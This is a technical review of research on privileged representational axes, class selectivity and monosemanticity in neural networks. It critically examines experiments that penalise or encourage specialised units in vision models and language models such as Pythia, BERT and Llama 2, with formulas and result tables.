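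At every layer, the networks trained to match were more accurate than those trained to avoid, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Each comparison was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but the gaps could still be small. Srivastava and colleagues reported no accuracies in their conference abstract. Their statistics imply 20 networks per comparison, presumably ten on each side. If accuracy varied by 0.3 points between random seeds, a gap of about 0.7 points would have been enough to reach that significance level.

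They measured the match with a score from Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*:

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ contains the responses of unit i in one network to a set of images, and yⱼ contains the responses of unit j in the other network to the same images. P contains non-negative pairing weights, which give every unit within a network the same total weight. If both layers have the same number of units, the best P pairs them one to one, and s is the average correlation between paired units.

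Rotating a layer's activations changes this score but not CKA. For example, rotating two uncorrelated units with equal variance by 45 degrees makes each new unit an equal mixture of the old ones, so the score falls from 1 to 0.71.

### Does this conflict with the harmlessness of low selectivity?

A network can keep the same axes while its selectivity index drops. The matching score uses correlations. Adding a constant to a unit's responses doesn't change these correlations, but a large enough constant brings the unit's index close to zero. A network could therefore match the reference perfectly and have almost no measured selectivity.

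Axes can also be useful when they are unrelated to class. A first-layer unit that detects vertical edges may respond about equally to all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Penalizing selectivity doesn't push the network away from using this unit, but penalizing it for matching a reference network with the same edge detector does.

Penalizing selectivity also did more harm in ResNet-20's late layers than in its early ones. The favoured axes in late layers probably carry more class information, so avoiding them may be more like suppressing selectivity.

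The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the axes themselves caused the difference in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues describe axes as privileged when networks favour them over others that carry the same information with the same geometry. But their penalty doesn't hold information and geometry fixed, because a network can lower the matching score either by rotating its activations or by learning different features. Learning different features could reduce accuracy regardless of the axes.

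The penalty could push a layer away from useful features because the layer may be unable to express them in rotated form. A layer mixes its inputs and then applies the ReLU to each unit. Rotating the reference's activations would require mixing them after the ReLU, which generally takes another layer.

The networks trained to match may also have had an advantage. The reference network had probably already learned CIFAR-10, so matching it would give the new network working features to copy, which could help a lot when training lasts only 20 epochs. Srivastava and colleagues mention no networks trained without the extra term, so the gap could exist because matching helped, because avoiding hurt, or both.

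Training networks to match a randomly rotated version of the reference layer could separate these explanations. These networks would have the same information to copy and the same kind of extra goal, so if they were still less accurate than networks matching the original units, the axes would be the likely reason. Some of the drop in accuracy might come from the difficulty of producing rotated activations with ReLUs, but Srivastava and colleagues propose that constraints of this kind are why some axes work better than others.

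### Why do networks favour particular axes?

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found similar axes in networks with different architectures and training objectives, and in human brains. If axes were arbitrary, independently trained networks shouldn't have the same ones.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a theorem that ties this agreement to the difficulty of the task. Suppose that two networks solve the same task and that, in two successive layers, the summed inputs to one network's units are an exact linear function of those in the other (plus a constant). Then

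share of matching axes ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the first of these layers and m is the smallest number that the task forces a network of this design to use there. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's images and the next layer reads its output. If a task requires 384 of a layer's 512 units, at least 75 percent of the axes must match, apart from their order and scale.

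The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. A unit with input z₁ bends where z₁ = 0, while a unit that mixes two inputs bends where z₁ + z₂ = 0. The next layer adds up these outputs, which can't move the bends. If the next layers of the two networks are also linearly related, the bends must be in the same places, so the units must have the same axes.

The theorem suggests why avoiding a reference network's axes could reduce accuracy. On a hard task, a network that avoids those axes can't carry linearly equivalent information in both layers, so it must compute something different. But the theorem doesn't rule out a different solution that is just as accurate, and it doesn't require the matching axes to be class-selective. Real networks also meet its conditions only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi proved a version that allows for small mismatches, but how many units real tasks require is still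 an open question.

Language models favour particular axes too, though only slightly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched units between pairs of models by their responses to 627 sentences. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the average difference rose from 0.003 before training, which isn't clearly different from zero, to 0.014 at the end, with most of the increase coming late in training.

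They found this in the residual stream, the running sum to which each block of a language model adds its output. No function like the ReLU acts on the stream's units one by one, so Yamins and Nayebi's theorem doesn't predict favoured axes there. De Varda and colleagues suggest the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

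Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, also found specialised units in vision transformer layers that have no non-linear function at their output. They called units specialised when a small share of them could predict much of a person's brain activity in response to photographs. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised units after learning to match images with text or learning from unlabelled images than after learning to classify ImageNet. Training to tell classes apart is therefore not what makes units specialise in this sense.

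## Do the findings carry over to language models and monosemantic features?

There is little evidence that the findings carry over. Research on language models mostly concerns whether a unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one feature of the input. Such a unit need not be class-selective. Some researchers report that models improve when training suppresses monosemantic units, while others report improvement when training encourages them. Neither group has shown that the change in monosemanticity caused the improvement.

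### Two different properties

A unit that detects only curves is monosemantic, but its class selectivity index could be close to 0 because cups, snakes and car tyres all have curves. A unit that responds to unrelated things can also have a high index. Suppose a unit in an ImageNet classifier has an average activation of 3 for goldfish and for school buses, and 0 for the other 998 classes. Its index is 0.998 because the index compares one of the two classes with the average over the other 999, and the second class barely raises that average.

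Any class-based score can therefore miss monosemantic units. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) note in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* that their own score could overlook units that respond to textures or parts of objects.

A language model also has no obvious set of classes. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its units may respond to a text's language, topic or punctuation. Researchers can label such features in advance, but the results then depend on which features they choose. Most of the studies below use scores that don't require labels, and these scores don't all measure the same thing.

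### Suppressing monosemantic units

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic units. In the Pythia language models, disabling a unit that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in larger models than in smaller ones. This may only reflect greater redundancy in the larger models.

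To find monosemantic units during training, they score each response:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the unit's response to the current input, z̄ is its average response to earlier inputs, and S² is the variance of those responses. Adding a constant to all of a unit's responses doesn't change φ, so this score avoids one weakness of the class selectivity index.

However, φ measures how unusual a response is, not how many features can cause it. If a unit has only two possible responses and gives the stronger one to a share p of inputs, the stronger response scores (1 − p)/p. That response scores 99 whether the unit responds to one feature found in 1 percent of inputs or to two unrelated features, each found in half a percent.

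Replacing a high-scoring response with the unit's average is the obvious way to suppress it, since this forces later layers to rely on other units, but Wang and colleagues argue that it can make the unit *more* monosemantic. Suppose a unit normally outputs 1 but outputs 7 for a cat. After the replacement, later layers receive 1 for the cat. Suppose also that the loss would fall if they received 2. If the program subtracts a fixed 6 from the response, training pushes the unit's original response up from 7 towards 8. If the program substitutes a constant 1, no gradient passes back through the unit, so its response to cats isn't trained.

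Their alternative, reverse deactivation, flips the sign of the gradient:

z′ = −z + (z̄ + z)

The program treats the part in brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the example, later layers still receive −7 + 8 = 1, but training can now raise this to 2 only by lowering z from 7 to 6, which makes the unit respond less to cats. Reverse deactivation weakens the response only if the original response was useful. If a weaker response would have lowered the loss, the method strengthens it instead.

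By default, the method suppresses only the highest-scoring unit. It was used while fine-tuning BERT (a language model) on the GLUE language tests, three sizes of the Swin image transformer on ImageNet, and a network that forecasts rainfall from radar images.

| Task | Ordinary training | Subtracting a constant | Reverse deactivation | Reverse deactivation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average, BERT | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
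| ImageNet accuracy, smallest Swin | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet accuracy, middle Swin | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy, largest Swin | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Rainfall, weighted squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 310.13 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

Most of these gains are small. The largest is on rainfall, where the tuned version cut the error by almost 4 percent but the default version made almost no difference. Tuning meant choosing the best of 25 combinations of how many units to suppress and how strongly to suppress them, which can inflate a gain. One test of grammatical judgement, CoLA, accounts for over 40 percent of the tuned gain on GLUE.

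Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for ImageNet. Treating the gains for the three model sizes (0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 points) as the sample gives their test statistic of 3.46. The test therefore doesn't show whether the gain would hold if the same model were retrained from a different random seed.

The ImageNet results are also weak evidence that lower monosemanticity improves accuracy. In the largest Swin, one training update with reverse deactivation lowered φ by 0.013 percent on average, while subtracting a constant raised it by 0.044 percent. Yet the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy at all three model sizes. Both keep later layers from depending too much on one unit, much as dropout does by randomly switching units off during training, and this could explain their small gains.

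### A penalty during pretraining

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, moved from fine-tuning to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Reverse deactivation did badly. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy on science questions (SciQ) from 64.3 to 44.6 percent when the prompt contained no examples. They suggest that early in training, many strong responses are mistakes rather than useful signals, a case in which the reversed gradient makes matters worse.

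They replaced it with a term in the loss, which makes this the closest counterpart in a language model to a negative α:

penalty = log (z − z̄)²

The penalty applies to the 2 percent of responses with the highest φ in each of the two middle layers. Because the formula leaves out the variance, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all of a unit's responses, which doesn't change φ. But the threshold for the top 2 percent of φ also fell, especially in the larger models, so shrinking can't be the whole effect.

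The main results cover three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (hard science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and SciQ. A fourth, ARC-Easy, appears only in the appendix. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with ordinary training.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Average change on the three main tests | Change on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
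| 70 million | 5 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| 410 million | 0 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| 410 million | 5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 0 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 5 | +0.5 | −1.6 |

Averaged over the four tests, the largest model gained 0.3 points without examples and nothing with them. Each test has only one or two thousand questions, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance. ARC-Challenge is especially uninformative because every model scored between 17 and 25 percent, no better than guessing among four answers.

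Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic units work like rote memory, which would help with easy questions and hinder with hard ones. This explanation fits the contrast between the two ARC tests, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the models couldn't yet answer the hard questions.

They also acknowledge that their analysis depends heavily on which features they label. To check whether they were suppressing the right responses, they counted how often a suppressed response came from an input without the unit's preferred feature. When they suppressed 1 percent of responses in the smallest model, 5 percent of the suppressed responses came from such inputs for features that marked human languages, compared with 67 percent for programming languages.

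### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic units?

The argument for suppression starts from the claim that monosemanticity falls as models grow. Wang and colleagues found this in six sizes of Pythia using φ. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent trend using a different score, based on a unit's incoming weights and bias. By this score, the two larger GPT-2 models tested were more monosemantic than a smaller one, while the still larger GPT-Neo was less so.

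Part of the disagreement may come from treating all units alike. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that respond in nearly the same way in independently trained models. The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the fraction of units that are shared falls by about 60 percent. The shared units also became more monosemantic in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. A larger model can therefore have more monosemantic units even though they make up a smaller fraction of its units.

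Even a reliable decline in monosemanticity with model size wouldn't show that suppressing monosemantic units helps. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, and the decline could be a side effect of any of them.

### Encouraging monosemanticity through decorrelation

Yan and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO raised their weight-based score in the early layers of GPT-2 models. In Llama 2, it made activations less alike across inputs, which they call feature decorrelation and treat as a stand-in for monosemanticity. They then added a term to the DPO loss that rewards decorrelation directly:

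penalty = ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

If each row of Z holds one input's activations, scaled to length 1, then ZZᵀ contains the cosine similarity between every pair of inputs' activations. The penalty is zero when the activations for different inputs are all at right angles to each other.

They compared this with ordinary DPO on three tasks: continuing a toxic prompt without toxicity, offering a positive view of a bad situation, and answering without just agreeing with the user. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. In the base Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 44 to 56 percent on toxicity and from 45.6 to 53.3 percent on positive reframing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the success rate on toxicity barely changed (56 to 57 percent), and a simple penalty on the size of activations did slightly better (58 percent).

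These gains are larger than those from suppression, but decorrelation is a poor measure of monosemanticity. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the cosine similarity between any two activation vectors unchanged, even if it turns monosemantic units into mixtures. Decorrelating the *units* instead wouldn't solve this, because the sum and difference of two uncorrelated features with equal variance are also uncorrelated.

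Yan and colleagues give some further evidence, including activations that varied more across units, which they take as a sign that each input activates only a few units. But they also offer an explanation of the gains that doesn't require monosemanticity, which is that DPO tends to overfit when there are few preference pairs, and decorrelation pushes the model to use more varied features. The results depended strongly on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks.

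The two studies don't directly contradict each other. One penalised rare, strong responses and tested general language understanding, while the other penalised similar activations and tested how well models follow preferences. A model could benefit from both penalties. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares the two studies and calls the question unsettled.

### Monosemantic features and wrong labels

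The largest reported benefit of monosemantic features comes from image classifiers trained on wrong labels. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained a ResNet-18 without labels. They used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features.

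Two methods made the features more monosemantic. Non-negative contrastive learning passes the features through a ReLU during the first stage, so that most are zero for any given image. A sparse autoencoder does not change the trained network but learns to re-express its features, here with only 256 active values per image.

| Features, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 90 percent wrong labels |
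|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 66.7% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn from such labels because the wrong ones are spread over 99 classes, so the right label is 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. The difficulty is keeping the classifier from memorising the errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured a feature's monosemanticity by taking the images that activate it and finding the share that belong to the most common class. This measures *class* selectivity, much like precision, and a curve detector would score badly on it. Their results are therefore more relevant to class-selective units than the paper's title suggests.

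However, the alignment of features with single units can't by itself explain the gain. Rotating the frozen features would also rotate the weights that a linear classifier learns by ordinary gradient descent from zero weights, so its predictions would stay the same. The gain must come from something a rotation preserves, such as the distance between classes. The ReLU and the autoencoder both change this distance, because they discard information as well as making features sparse.

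Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using two features x₁ and x₂ and a label that depends on which is larger. They compare a monosemantic unit, x₁, with a polysemantic one (a unit that responds to several features), x₁ − x₂, and score how well each separates the two classes:

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's response within each class. They prove that the monosemantic unit scores at least as well when a quarter or more of the labels are wrong. But J depends on the scale of the responses. Halving all of a unit's responses doubles J, although a classifier could compensate by doubling its weights. Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead removes this dependence, and the polysemantic unit then still scores higher with a quarter of the labels wrong (0.88 against 0.65). The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental gain.

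They applied the idea to language models by fine-tuning Llama 2 with ReLUs inside LoRA, a small set of added weights. On a sentiment task, accuracy rose from 92.8 percent with ordinary LoRA to 94.8 percent, and an automatic score for harmful responses fell from 7.9 to 3.5. On a set of general instructions, the harm score hardly changed (6.12 to 6.04). They measured how many of these models' activations were zero, but not whether the remaining ones were monosemantic.

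### Does this conflict with the results on corrupted images?

Networks trained to have less selective units did better on corrupted images, which seems to conflict with the finding that monosemantic features do better when labels are wrong. The two problems are different, because wrong labels affect what the classifier learns and not what it sees at test time. But this difference doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers with correct labels and tested them on images with added noise. Both kinds of monosemantic features again did better, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

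The differences between the networks probably matter more. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every hidden layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured it only in the final features, where class information is most useful. A network could have both selective final features and unselective early layers that cope well with noise. The sparse autoencoder doesn't change the network, so its gains aren't evidence about whether training should make hidden units more selective.

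A positive α also reduces accuracy on clean images, while both of these methods left it almost unchanged. The regularizer, rather than selectivity itself, may therefore cause some of the fragility of highly selective networks. The comparison suggested for gated networks, which uses α to give an ordinary layer the same selectivity index, would test this if run on noisy images.

### Has anyone trained a transformer this way?

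No published study appears to have used the class selectivity index to train a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers have used the index only to measure networks trained in other ways. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies it to image networks trained without labels, and *Feature contamination* applies a close variant to a vision transformer.

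In the closest recent experiment, Ranka and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet-100 with a loss term that makes neighbouring units' weights similar. They scored each unit's class selectivity from 0, if its activation is spread evenly over the classes, to 1, if it is active for only one class. Average selectivity hardly changed, from 0.234 to 0.236, while accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent. But the 16 units most active for a class became more influential as a group. Copying their activations from one image to another changed the network's output 2.8 times as much as copying those of 16 random units, compared with 1.7 times after ordinary training. The organisation of units can therefore change with almost no change in their average selectivity, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when selectivity changes.

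In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect that suppressing specialised units could make some tasks harder to learn. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting a number. Although training used no cluster labels or regularizer, about 16 percent of the active ReLU units aligned with a single cluster, and two thirds of those got most of their activation from it. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, such networks can need far less data than methods that use one small set of features for all clusters. They didn't penalise the specialised units, so a network might still learn these tasks equally well without them.

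A more direct test of a language model could use the language of each text as its class. These labels are reliable and easy to obtain, and with nine languages every minibatch could contain many examples of each. Many units in transformers can have negative activations, for which the class selectivity index doesn't work, so d′ would be a safer choice. Training several copies of the model with positive and negative α, and measuring the loss separately for each language, would show whether the model performs worse without units that specialise in one language.
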